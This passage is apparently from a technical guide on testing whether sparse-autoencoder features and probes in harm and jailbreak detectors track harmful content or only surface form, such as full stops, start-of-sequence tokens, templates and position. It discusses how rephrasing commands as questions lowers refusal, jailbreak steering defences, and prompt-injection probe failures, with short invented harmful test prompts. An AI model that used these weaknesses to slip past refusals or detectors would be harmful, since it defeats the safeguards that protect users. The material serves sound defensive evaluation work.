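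They argue that a detector of AI text has good reason to use formatting if AI models consistently write in a certain format across contexts. This is a fair reply to treating every punctuation feature as spurious, but it depends on the format being consistent across contexts. Every detector they trained on these reviews was almost perfect, which they take as a sign of confounds in the data. The case for using formatting to detect harm is weaker, because the form of harmful text varies freely.

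The grammatical form of a request is a harder case because it affects how models themselves respond to harm. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms, including several kinds of question, and gave them to 16 models. Every model refused less reliably in at least one of these forms. Yet the information about harm inside the models was fairly stable, since a simple classifier trained on the activations for commands recognized harmful requests about equally well in every form, with around 70% accuracy.

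In Gemma 2 2B, the team found a feature labeled as responding to imperative verbs and commands. Strengthening it made the model refuse every harmful request that it had answered in another form. Strengthening random features changed only 18% of these answers. Strengthening the imperative feature also made the model refuse about half to two thirds of the harmless requests it had been answering, though these were chosen to resemble harmful ones.

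The feature is therefore structural and also a partial cause of refusal. It could reasonably belong in a feature set for predicting when this model will refuse. Including it in a detector of harmful text would be a mistake, because it would also fire on "Write a poem about spring." A developer who selects features by comparing refused prompts with answered ones will probably find features like this, just as the comparison of HarmBench with Alpaca produced a question-mark feature.

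Klerings and colleagues trace the problem partly to training data. In the three public collections they examined, 59% to 87% of prompts at each stage of training ended in a command. Training a model on safety examples in more varied forms greatly reduced the differences, but the model then refused plain commands less reliably.

### How to tell the cases apart

The most direct test is to change the content and the punctuation mark one at a time. Tigges and colleagues built sentence pairs that differ only in sentiment, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible", which have the same length and format. If a feature's activation at the full stop stays the same when the content changes, the feature is responding to the full stop.

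To test whether a feature that fires on a punctuation mark or number responds to content, a developer must change the words before that mark or number. In the models discussed here, attention reaches only earlier tokens, so later tokens cannot affect a token's activation. In "My dog weighs 20–30 kg. How much food does it need?", the activations at "20–30" would be exactly the same if the question were about poison. A developer who compared the two prompts at that position would wrongly conclude that the feature ignores content.

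The next check measures how often a suspected full-stop feature fires on the full stops in ordinary text, such as a sample of web pages. If it fires on 9,800 out of 10,000, it is a full-stop feature. If it fires on 40, it depends on something else, and comparing those 40 sentences with 40 random ones may show what. A low rate doesn't prove that the feature responds to meaning, because a feature that fires only on full stops after a closing bracket would also have a low rate.

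A developer should also check weak activations, since automatic labels usually leave them out but a detector may still react to them. Suppose a feature reaches 9 at full stops after threats and 0.5 at all other full stops. Its strongest examples would all be threats, so "threats" would seem a good label. But under the Qwen Team's rule, which flags any activation above zero, the feature would flag almost every text with a full stop.

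Tigges and colleagues divided the full range of activations along their sentiment direction into 20 equal-width intervals, drew 20 tokens from each and had GPT-4 classify them. Positive and negative words dominated the two ends, and neutral words filled the middle. A developer can do the same for an SAE feature, sampling from just above zero to its maximum and adding some texts on which the feature does not fire.

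Dugan and colleagues sample examples in a similar way before a language model writes the label. They group texts by the feature's maximum activation, include a group where it is inactive, and show the model ten examples. They test the label by having the model predict which group each of 50 texts belongs to. One weakness is that they highlight only tokens with activations above a tenth of the feature's overall maximum. In the invented example above, the weak full stops would be unmarked because 0.5 is less than a tenth of 9.

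Even good sampling can miss a condition that always holds in the data. Dugan and colleagues describe a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears without "Hello" in the sample, the label will probably be just "Tom", and it will pass every test on the same sample. When they informally compared some of their features with rules generated from the labels, about half of the labels were almost exact and the rest were too broad to some degree. A punctuation feature's label, such as "full stops", could therefore hide a dependence on content, which is another reason to write new sentences instead of relying on existing text.

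### Worked example: a full stop

Suppose a feature fires at the full stop in "I will hurt you." At least four explanations are possible. The feature may respond to any full stop, to a violent word earlier in the sentence, to a threat, or to any full stop but more strongly after a threat. The table uses invented values to show the activations expected under each explanation.

| Text | Any full stop | Violent word | Threat | Any full stop, stronger after a threat |
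|---|---|---|---|---|
| I will hurt you. | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| I will help you. | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| I will never hurt you. | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| I will hurt you | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing "hurt" with "help" identifies the feature that responds to any full stop. Adding "never" then distinguishes a feature that responds to the violent word from one that responds to the threat. Negation is a fair test because models take it into account. Tigges and colleagues found that in GPT-2, negating words such as "doubt" usually reversed their sentiment between the first and tenth layers.

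The feature in the last column is useless under a rule that flags everything above zero, but a threshold of 4 would make it a usable threat feature.

The final row shows that all four share a limit. A feature that fires only at full stops will miss a threat typed without one, even if it responds to the threat itself. A developer can replace the full stop with an exclamation mark or a line break to test whether the feature also fires at other sentence endings. The developer should then repeat the whole comparison with several dozen sets of sentences, because a single pair of words may differ in ways unrelated to threats.

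### Worked example: a numeric range

Suppose a feature labeled "numeric ranges" scored well because the harmful texts include questions about overdoses. It may respond to any range written in digits, any large number written in digits, or a dangerous dose. Again, the values are invented.

| Text | Any range in digits | Any large number in digits | Dangerous dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| These are painkillers. Can I take 80–90 at once? | 5 | 5 | 5 |
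| These are painkillers. Can I take 1–2 at once? | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| These are short poems. Can I read 80–90 at once? | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| These are painkillers. Can I take 85 at once? | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| These are painkillers. Can I take eighty to ninety at once? | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Each edit changes one thing. The second text keeps the format but uses a smaller, safe range. The third uses the same digits to count poems. The fourth gives a single number instead of a range, and the fifth spells the numbers out, but both keep the dangerous dose. Only a feature that responds to the dangerous dose would fire on the first, fourth and fifth texts and not on the other two.

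The developer should record the strongest activation from the first digit (or number word) to the end of the text, because reading only the digits could make a dose feature look inactive. Tokenizers usually split "80–90" into several tokens, and the model may not combine the number with the painkillers until later in the sentence, perhaps at the question mark.

Ordinary text is another check, since most number ranges there are years, pages, scores or prices. A feature that fires on most of these ranges is responding to the format, whatever its score on the original data.

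If the feature does respond to dangerous doses, whether to keep it depends on the detector's purpose. The person asking about 80 to 90 painkillers may be at risk, worried about someone else, or writing a story. A detector meant to find people who need help should use the feature, but one meant to find malicious requests would need other evidence before flagging the text.

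## Examining features of the sequence start and chat template

A feature that fires only on the BOS token does not depend on the text, unlike a full-stop feature, which depends on how the text is written. In most language models, tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so the activation at the BOS token, which comes first, is the same in every prompt, and so is the value of every feature there.

Such a feature fires on every text, harmful or harmless, so its PPV equals the prevalence. On a test set that is 90% harmful, its PPV of 90% and F1 of 0.95 look excellent, but its lift is 1 and its AUC is 0.5.

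The same reasoning applies to the opening part of a chat template. If every prompt begins with the same template tokens and the same system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), the activations at those tokens are identical across prompts. Activations at template tokens after the user's message can vary, because they can carry information from the message.

### How the start of a sequence can reveal the label

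The argument assumes that both classes reach the model in the same format. A feature of the sequence start can separate them if they don't:

- One class lacks the BOS token, for example because the developer applied the chat template, which supplies it, only to the harmful prompts. A BOS feature then has a PPV of 100%. In deployment, where every prompt has a BOS token, it flags everything.
- One class has two BOS tokens. This happens when the template writes a BOS token into the text and the tokenizer adds another. The second one has a token before it, so its activation can differ from the first one's, and a feature that fires only there identifies the doubled class.
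- The classes have different templates or system prompts. Every activation after the first differing token can then differ too, including those inside the user's message.
- The developer cuts long texts at the front to fit a length limit. Only the long texts lose their BOS token, so if the harmful texts are longer, a missing BOS token predicts harm.
- The request comes first in one class and after other text in the other. Features that respond to the start of the sequence then fire on the request in only one of them.

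Some models have no BOS token. If the sequence has no fixed opening either, the first word of the text takes the first position, and a feature there can respond to that word. If most harmful prompts begin with "Write" and most harmless ones with "What", such a feature can separate the classes by grammar.

### Very large activations at the first token

The first token also tends to have a far larger activation than the rest. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) examines a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. In 17 of the model's 18 layers, the largest value in the BOS activation was 1,049 to 3,784 times the median.

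Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how such values arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add extreme values to a few positions in the activation, always the same ones. In each affected position, the amount added is approximately

λ(s · h)²

where h is the token's normalized activation, s is a fixed direction and λ is a large constant. Doubling the match between h and s therefore quadruples the output. The first token can attend only to itself, so it undergoes the same transformation in every prompt. Delimiters such as full stops sometimes behave similarly.

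The extreme values persist until late blocks cancel them. In Qwen3-8B, they appear in layer 7 of 36 and last until the final two layers, so they affect most of the layers a developer would consider for a detector.

The size of these activations depends on the model's design. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an experiment in which an extra gate in the attention block reduced the largest activation from 1,053 to 125. According to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), the BOS activation in Gemma 7B is large from the start, and the gap between it and the other tokens' activations opens because the other activations shrink. Developers therefore have to measure the effect in their own model.

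One extreme value in the BOS token's activation can make many SAE features fire misleadingly. Each feature's value begins as a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. If one of those numbers is 1,000, a weight of only 0.1 adds 100 to the sum, while a real match with the feature's topic might add 8. The feature would then fire far more strongly on the BOS token than on its topic.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found features like this in Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. The activations of these features on the BOS token can be orders of magnitude higher than on ordinary text. Six of their eight examples are:

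| Layer | Automatic label | Activation on the BOS token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Occurrences of the word "this" | 245 |
| 10 | Numerical data related to years and events in history | 123.5 |
| 10 | Formatted sections or placeholders within text | 140 |
| 20 | Monetary values and financial information | 156 |
| 20 | Weight loss and body shaping techniques | 100.5 |
| 30 | Skincare and personal well-being | 131 |

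None of the labels mentions the start of the sequence, but they may not be wrong. Ronge and colleagues steered the model with the money and weight-loss features, changing the strength of each feature while the model was writing. In many cases the output changed in line with the label, although the model was somewhat more erratic than when steered with other features. These features probably carry some information about their topics as well as responding to the BOS token.

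Maximum pooling discards the information about the topic. If the weight-loss feature reaches 8 on words about dieting and 100.5 on the BOS token, its pooled value is 100.5 for every text. A developer would either reject a useful feature or, under a rule that flags any activation above zero, flag every text. A smaller BOS activation causes a milder problem. The coffee feature that Ronge and colleagues studied activates about as strongly on the BOS token as on text about coffee, so pooling would hide any mention of coffee that activates the feature less than the BOS token does.

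Ronge and colleagues also found features that fire on more than 90% of tokens. One of them, labeled as references to climate change, fires on 96.67%. It would fire on almost every text, so the argument about PPV applies to it too, although it has no special connection to the first token.

Fang and colleagues chose maximum pooling because a few words are often enough to make a text unsafe, and averaging would dilute them. However, the maximum is sensitive to outliers, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes. In *Before the Last Token* (2026), taking the maximum of a safety probe's score over all positions flagged 100% of the jailbreak prompts, but also 100% of the prompts in XSTest, a benchmark for false alarms on harmless requests that sound dangerous. A high score at one fixed position would produce this result, but so could high scores elsewhere.

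Mean pooling creates a different problem by making a constant activation on the BOS token vary with text length. A feature with the value 40 on the BOS token and zero elsewhere averages 4 over a text of 10 tokens and 0.4 over a text of 100.

### A jailbreak defense built on start-of-sequence features

The clearest case of start-of-sequence features in a safety feature set comes from a defense against jailbreaks. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, introduced a method called CC-Delta. It takes a harmful request on its own and the same request inside a jailbreak text, and compares the features on the tokens of the request:

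1. Average each feature over the request's tokens in both versions, and subtract the jailbreak average from the plain one to get a difference d.
2. Discard features for which d is nonzero in more than 95% of pairs, because these probably reflect the template or style.
3. Keep features whose differences consistently have the same sign, according to a statistical test corrected for the number of features.
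4. Rank these by |median(d)| / (standard deviation of d + ε), where ε is a small constant.
5. While the model runs, steer it by adding the average differences of the top features to its activations.

Both versions in each pair are harmful, so comparing them cannot identify features for harm. However, the request's position differs, because the plain request comes first in the prompt and the same request inside a jailbreak usually comes after other text.

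Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, reproduced the selection and examined the top 25 features. They wanted to know how much of the preceding text each feature depends on. For a feature a that fires at token T, they calculate how strongly its value z would respond to a small change in the input x at each position t up to T:

J(t) = ‖∂z(T) / ∂x(t)‖²

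They divide by the total to get shares that add up to 1, and take the entropy of the shares:

p(t) = J(t) / Σ J(t′)

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

H is the feature's nonlocality, measured in bits and averaged over many places where the feature fires. If one position has all the influence, H is 0. If eight positions share it equally, H is 3, and if all 128 tokens in a window share it equally, H is 7. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature for the name "Robert" scored 0.98 bits and a feature for expressions of uncertainty scored about 5.

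Nonlocality is only a rough guide to what a feature represents. Lin and colleagues compared it with the token-insertion test by Ma and colleagues, which separates features that respond to a few inserted tokens from those that depend on context. The context-dependent feature had the higher nonlocality in 73% to 84% of random pairs. A low score also doesn't show whether a feature responds to surface form or to harmful content, because a feature for the word "anthrax" would presumably score as low as one for "Robert".

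Of the 25 features from CC-Delta, 21 had a nonlocality of exactly 0. They fired almost only at the first position of the plain request, and did not fire on the same words inside a jailbreak. Their score is 0 because a feature at the first token can depend only on that token. A plot of activation by position would have shown the same thing with much less computation.

Lin and colleagues then steered the model with the 21 positional features and with the other four, which respond to content. They measured the share of 404 harmful requests that the model successfully defended against, both when the requests were inside a type of jailbreak not used for selection and when they appeared alone. The size column gives the length of the vector added to the activations.

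| Steering | Size | Unseen jailbreak | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.511 | 0.963 |
| All 25 features | 3.19 | 0.887 | 0.963 |
| 21 positional features | 2.04 | 0.911 | 0.915 |
| 4 content features | 2.40 | 0.504 | 0.954 |
| Random direction | 2.04 | 0.630 | 0.943 |
| Random direction | 3.19 | 0.775 | 0.966 |

The positional features alone did slightly better against the jailbreak than all 25 together, and the content features had essentially no effect. But part of the benefit does not depend on which features are chosen. A random direction of the same size gave about 30% of the positional features' improvement, and a larger one gave about 70% of the improvement from all 25. The positional features also made the model somewhat less safe on plain requests.

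Lin and colleagues leave open why the positional features help. The added vector may make a request in the middle of a jailbreak resemble a request at the start of a prompt, which the model nearly always refuses.

The ranking formula helps to explain why so many positional features were selected. Suppose a feature has the value c on the first token of each plain request and zero elsewhere. Its average over a request of T tokens is c/T. Both the median and the standard deviation are then multiplied by c, so c cancels out of the score. All such features get practically the same score, however strongly they fire, and the score depends only on how much the requests vary in length. By contrast, a feature for explosives that is active in a fifth of the requests has a median difference of zero, so it scores zero.

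Step 2 should have removed any feature that fires on the first token of every plain request. The features that passed must have shown no difference in at least 5% of pairs. This could happen if the first token was the first word of the request and the features did not fire on a few of those words.

### What the original authors concluded

Assogba and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that their features relate to how jailbreaks work rather than to surface formatting. They selected the features using five types of jailbreak, but steering with them also worked on other types, including attacks that completely rewrite the request and attacks that adapt to the model's answers.

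The steering transfers to new attacks, but this is weak evidence about what the features represent. Assogba and colleagues show that steering amounts to adding one fixed vector to the activations, whatever the prompt contains. The transfer shows that this vector affects refusal in many situations, which can happen even if the features don't recognize an attack.

They are more cautious about individual features, which they found hard to interpret. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the labels of the top 25 features include musicians, healthy drinks, Java classes and circular shapes. All 25 activated more weakly when the request was inside a jailbreak, and 19 didn't activate at all. They suggest that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that are active on the plain request.

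The positional explanation fits these figures well. The 19 inactive features have almost the same average on plain requests, between 10.7 and 11.2, although their labels have nothing in common. If these are averages over the tokens of a request, an activation of about 150 on the first of 14 tokens would produce them. Ronge and colleagues measured activations in that range on the BOS token in similar SAEs. A jailbreak would also appear to suppress a start-of-sequence feature even if it didn't, because the feature would still fire at the beginning of the jailbreak text, while CC-Delta covers only the tokens of the request.

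Lin and colleagues ran their audit on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and describe it as the model used in the original study, but Assogba and colleagues list Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original study also covers two Gemma models and one Qwen model, and a strong effect often required tens or hundreds of features, so the proportion of positional features may be different in that study.

Like the feature for commands in Gemma 2 2B discussed earlier, these 21 features can change how often a model refuses even though they don't represent harm. Developers sometimes steer with a feature to confirm its meaning, and these features would have passed that test. A detector that included them would fire on the start of almost any prompt.

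### Features that track position throughout a text

Other features respond to position beyond the first token. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* describes such features in GPT-2 small, which adds a learned position vector to every token's embedding before the first layer. An SAE trained on these sums learned position features, even though no layer had yet processed the text.

Newer models also have position features, such as the distance trackers in Gemma 2 2B discussed earlier. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues identified these trackers with a test that developers can reuse. They ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each through the model and measured how strongly each activation pointed in a feature's direction. They then calculated the rank correlation between this value and the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the input. A feature counted as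 a position tracker if any of the three correlations was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

After maximum pooling, a feature that rises with distance from the start reaches its highest value at the end of the text, so it measures the text's length. A feature that rises with distance from the last full stop measures the length of the longest sentence. Either feature can separate short, direct requests from long jailbreak texts without any information about harm.

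Paragraph trackers may still differ between classes after a developer normalizes the layout by removing line breaks. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that these features did not respond to line breaks added purely as formatting. The features seem to follow real breaks between paragraphs.

### Checks for position and template features

1. Count the BOS tokens in the final token sequences, after all formatting and truncation. Every text should have exactly one, at the first position, if the model uses a BOS token. Then compare the opening tokens across the classes one by one, because a different system prompt won't change the count.
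2. Run every text through the same formatting code, with the template and system prompt that the detector will encounter in use. If a text is too long, shorten the message before adding the template.
3. Ignore the BOS token and the fixed opening when pooling, but leave them in the input. Deleting the BOS token from the input may simply move the large activation to the first word. Ignoring the opening loses no information about the text, because its activations are the same in every prompt. For template tokens after the message, compare results with and without them.
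4. List any other tokens with unusually large activations, for example those more than ten times as long as the median activation vector. A filter based on a list of special tokens will miss an ordinary first word or the first full stop. Handle such tokens separately, because a full stop can also carry content.
5. Plot each feature's average activation against position, separately for each class, counting once from the start and once from the end. A BOS feature has a single peak at the first position, a template feature has peaks at fixed positions, and a position tracker has a steady slope.
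6. Place neutral text of several lengths before the same request. If the peak moves with the request, the feature responds to something in it. If the peak stays at the first position, the feature marks the start of the sequence. When comparing plain requests with longer prompts that contain them, put enough neutral text before the plain ones that both begin at the same position.

A feature can show a slope in the plot without tracking position. If people usually put the harmful part of a request at the end, a feature for that content will also rise toward the end. The neutral text helps here too, because it changes the request's distance from the start without changing the request.

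## Testing whether the signal is harm or form

After examining a feature, a developer can guess what it responds to. To test the guess, the developer changes the form of a text while keeping its meaning, or the reverse, and measures how the feature or the whole detector responds.

### Inserting a feature's top tokens into unrelated text

Ma and colleagues, whose theorem suggests that SAEs keep a stable cue more easily than varied content, devised a test of this kind for features that seem to represent reasoning. They worked with 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts. In each one, they took the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d between the reasoning texts and ordinary text from the Pile. They tested each feature in four steps:

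1. Average the feature's activation over all occurrences of each token in the reasoning texts, and rank the tokens by this average. Do the same for pairs of neighboring tokens that occur at least three times and for triples that occur at least twice.
2. Insert a few of the top items into ordinary texts that contain no reasoning. The team inserted three single tokens (at the front, spread through the text, or in place of random words), two pairs, or one triple. They also tried inserting tokens together with the words that usually precede them.
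3. Take the feature's maximum activation in each text, and calculate Cohen's d between the altered texts and the originals.
4. Classify the feature by the largest shift that any of these insertions produced.

| Cohen's d of the shift | p-value | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Below 0.01 | Token-driven |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Below 0.01 | Partially token-driven |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Below 0.05 | Weakly token-driven |
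| Below 0.2 | Any, or 0.05 and above at any d | Context-dependent |

If a feature fires on a web page after a few stray tokens are added, it doesn't need reasoning to fire, because three tokens such as "wait" don't turn the page into an argument.

Between 45% and 90% of the candidates fell into one of the first three classes, depending on the configuration. The lowest cut-off is lenient, though. If activations are roughly normally distributed, a d of 0.2 means that a random altered text scores above a random original 56% of the time, compared with 50% for no effect. Taking the largest of several shifts also makes a feature more likely to pass the cut-off by chance. At the strictest cut-off, the altered text would score higher 71% of the time. The share of token-driven features at that cut-off was between 23% and 66% in the 14 configurations that cover the study's three main models. A large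 share of the candidates therefore depended heavily on a few tokens, but the 45% to 90% range includes many that depended on them only slightly.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

A feature can ignore single tokens and still respond to a turn of phrase. For the context-dependent features, Ma and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top tokens and strongest examples, and asked for a hypothesis about what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of text to break the link with reasoning:

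- **False positives** contain the suspected pattern but no reasoning. They counted if the feature rose above half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts.
- **False negatives** are paraphrases of the reasoning texts that activated the feature most. They keep the reasoning and change the wording, and they counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three valid examples of each kind. It then judged the feature on all the evidence. It examined 248 features, accepted none as a genuine reasoning feature, and classed 236 as confounds with high confidence. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

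This was a severe test, because a model that searches for failures over ten rounds will find some for almost any feature. The same model wrote the counterexamples and judged the feature. A developer who uses this procedure should first run it on a feature whose meaning is well established. If that feature fails too, the criteria are too strict to be useful.

### What changes when the target is harm

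Reasoning takes several sentences, but a single word can account for much of the harm in a text. The meaning of an insertion result therefore depends on which tokens the developer inserted. A feature that fires when full stops or digits are added to a recipe responds to form, but one that fires when "anthrax" is added responds to a word. This second feature can't be said to detect harmful intent, though it may still be useful in a detector that flags suspicious texts for closer review.

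Inserting a triple such as "will kill you" can also turn a neutral message into a threat, in which case a feature that fires on it is working correctly. A person or a model therefore has to check that the altered texts are still harmless. They also have to check that paraphrases of harmful requests are still harmful, since rewording can soften a request.

The test also has a blind spot for common punctuation. Suppose a feature has the value 4 on every text with a full stop and 0 on every other text, and a share q of the unrelated texts already contain a full stop. Inserting one into every text then gives

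d = √(2(1 − q) / q)

If half the texts already contain a full stop, d is 1.4 and the feature is clearly token-driven, but if 99% do, d is 0.14 and the feature counts as context-dependent, even though it responds only to full stops. Inserting a token also cannot raise the maximum of a feature that already peaks on the BOS token, unless pooling ignores that position. For common marks, the developer should start from texts that lack the mark, or delete it from texts that have it and measure how much the activation falls.

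A feature that fires at full strength on harmless sentences with a full stop fails one of these tests, so it is not a pure detector of threats. It may still carry some information about threats, because a feature can respond to both a cue and the content that accompanies it. Ma and colleagues add that the information may also be spread over many features, none of which would pass alone.

Passing these tests does not prove that an interpretation of a feature is correct, because the tests cover only the changes someone thought to try. For example, a feature that responds to the opening phrase of a popular jailbreak would pass every test that inserts punctuation, even though it detects wording rather than harm.

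### Swapping the content of a whole detector's inputs

A detector may combine hundreds of features or read the activations directly, so it needs a test of its own. Wang, Wei and colleagues investigated why their classifiers failed on new harmful datasets and found that the failure was not limited to Llama 3.1 8B. Across seven models, the probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets, usually only slightly more accurate than the word-count classifiers. But with ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful training data, the probes recognized at most 7.5% of the prompts in HarmBench, on Llama, and none on Gemma 3 27B. With a different collection, BeaverTailsEval, they recognized between 10.5% and 30.5%.

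The team then asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful words in each harmful prompt without changing the grammar or length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". These new prompts are harmless, so a probe that detects harm should not flag them. Across three models and four harmful datasets, the probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of them. Finally, GPT-4o reworded the harmless prompts in a different style, and accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The table shows the accuracies for the two datasets that went through both steps, with Alpaca as the harmless training data.

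| Model | Dataset | Original data | Harmful content replaced | Replaced and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

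The choice of classifier made little difference. On Gemma 3 4B, a logistic regression and a small neural network also fell to between 23% and 30% on the prompts with replaced content. Vocabulary mattered as well as phrasing, since the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, such as a question about killing a Python process.

The instructions for the swap asked GPT-4o for harmless words that sound or look like the harmful ones, and gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". Some of the resulting prompts must have been odd, and the probes may have reacted to the oddness or to the similar spelling. Rewording would remove both problems along with the original phrasing, so the recovery can't be attributed to grammar alone. The test also seems to have included altered copies of the probes' training prompts, which would make false alarms more likely.

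*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) found the same kind of failure with closer controls. It tested probes for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. The study compared each attack with the same moment in the same task without the injected text, and with a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. Across six models, probes trained in the usual way flagged a median of 80% of the cases without an injection and 98% of the harmless notices. A classifier that received only text lengths and the position in the conversation had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test, so a high score on that test required no information from the model.

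Even so, the probes' median AUC for ranking attacks above the matching cases without an injection was 0.87, so they had learned something about the injected text. But at the default threshold, the other cues were enough to trigger a flag. Wang, Wei and colleagues report only accuracies for their swapped prompts, so their probes may also have scored the harmful originals higher than the harmless copies. A developer who runs a content swap should calculate both the false-alarm rate and the AUC.

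### Why a failed probe doesn't mean the model lacks the concept

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which can hide a concept that the model represents. Suppose, for example, that each activation contains two numbers. The content number is 1 for harmful text and −1 for harmless text. The form number is 3 for one style of writing and −3 for another. In the training data, every harmful text has the first style and every harmless text has the second, so harmful texts are at (1, 3) and harmless texts are at (−1, −3).

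Either number alone would separate the classes. A linear classifier with the usual penalty on large weights uses both, in proportion to how far apart the classes are on each, which gives

score = 1 × content + 3 × form

| Text | Score when form matches the label in training | Score when training includes all four combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, first style | 1 + 9 = 10 | 1 |
| Harmless, first style | −1 + 9 = 8 | −1 |
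| Harmful, second style | 1 − 9 = −8 | 1 |
| Harmless, second style | −1 − 9 = −10 | −1 |

With zero as the threshold, the first classifier flags harmless text in the first style and misses harmful text in the second, the pattern Wang, Wei and colleagues found. If the training data contain all four combinations equally often, form no longer predicts the label, so the classifier puts all its weight on content and gets every case right. The activations are identical in both columns, and only the training data differ. Kale and Vishwanath saw this in practice. Adding matched harmless cases to the training data sharply cut false alarms with the same type of classifier.

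Wang, Wei and colleagues also have direct evidence that the information was available. They asked three of the same models whether prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench were harmful, and the models were right for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each dataset. Llama 3.1 8B recognized 99.5% of the HarmBench prompts as harmful, though its probe had missed most of them. The team concludes that the weakness lies in the probes. However, they used only the original datasets, where words and phrasing largely separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Asking the models about the prompts with replaced content would have been a stronger test of whether they distinguish harm from form.

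Experiments that change a model's activations also suggest that the model represents harmfulness as something more than a readiness to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) describes a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Adding either one could make Llama 3 refuse harmless instructions, but in a task designed to separate the two, they had opposite effects on the model's answers. However, the harmfulness direction is a difference between the average activations for groups of prompts, so it could partly reflect form if those groups differ in form.

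### Better results with different data and prompts

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The same alarming words occur in both groups, so those words don't reveal a prompt's label. Each type of safe prompt has an unsafe counterpart, and Tsatsos always tested the probe on types left out of its training.

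On four models, the probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93. The best text-only classifier, which used short character strings, reached 0.73, and prompt length alone gave 0.51. The probes therefore used information that simple text statistics do not capture. A more capable text classifier would narrow the gap, so the result doesn't show how much of the probes' advantage comes from recognizing harm.

The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, a benchmark they were not trained on. They scored 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the classifier. At their default threshold, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

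Tsatsos describes the OR-Bench result as a partial reproduction of the negative findings by Wang, Wei and colleagues. The two studies are consistent with each other. A probe relies on words and phrasing when they reveal the label in training, and learns something more useful when they don't, though part of what it learns is still the appearance of harm. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so some of the apparent errors may be labeling mistakes.

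Another way to improve a probe is to change what the model is doing when the probe reads it. David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's prompt to begin the answer by classifying the input, and read the activation at the end of the instruction. They tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. Adding the instruction raised the average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 points on Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 points on Qwen3.5 9B, where there was little room for improvement. The AUC rose in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset.

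The wording of the categories hardly mattered. Asking the model to sort inputs into "A" and "B", without explaining either, improved the average on Llama by 3.6 points, almost as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign". An unrelated fact about the ocean had no such effect on Llama. The gain can't come from alarming vocabulary in the instruction, since "A" and "B" contain no words about attacks. But it is hard to see why an instruction that never mentions harm would make the activation represent harm specifically. David and Fomin therefore claim only that the probe transfers better, not that it detects harmfulness.

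### A two-by-two test for one feature

Each of these results compares only some combinations of content and form. A developer can cover all four by writing harmful and harmless versions of each prompt, each with and without the suspect mark. For a feature suspected of responding to full stops, one set could be "Explain how to poison a dog" and "Explain how to wash a dog", each with and without a full stop.

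The following averages are invented. Each is the average of the feature's maximum activation over 100 such sets, excluding the BOS token and the fixed template.

| | With full stop | Without full stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 6 | 1 |
| **Harmless** | 4 | 1 |

Three quantities summarize the table:

- **The effect of the mark** is the average difference between the columns. It is 5 for harmful prompts and 3 for harmless ones, so the average is 4.
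- **The effect of harm** is the average difference between the rows. It is 2 with a full stop and 0 without one, so the average is 1.
- **The interaction** is the difference between the two effects of the mark, 5 − 3 = 2. It would be zero if the mark added the same amount to harmful and harmless prompts.

This feature responds mainly to the full stop. It carries some information about harm, but only when the prompt has a full stop, so the average effect of harm, which is 1, doesn't match the effect in either column. A feature that tracked harm itself would show a large difference between the rows, and that difference would be the same in both columns.

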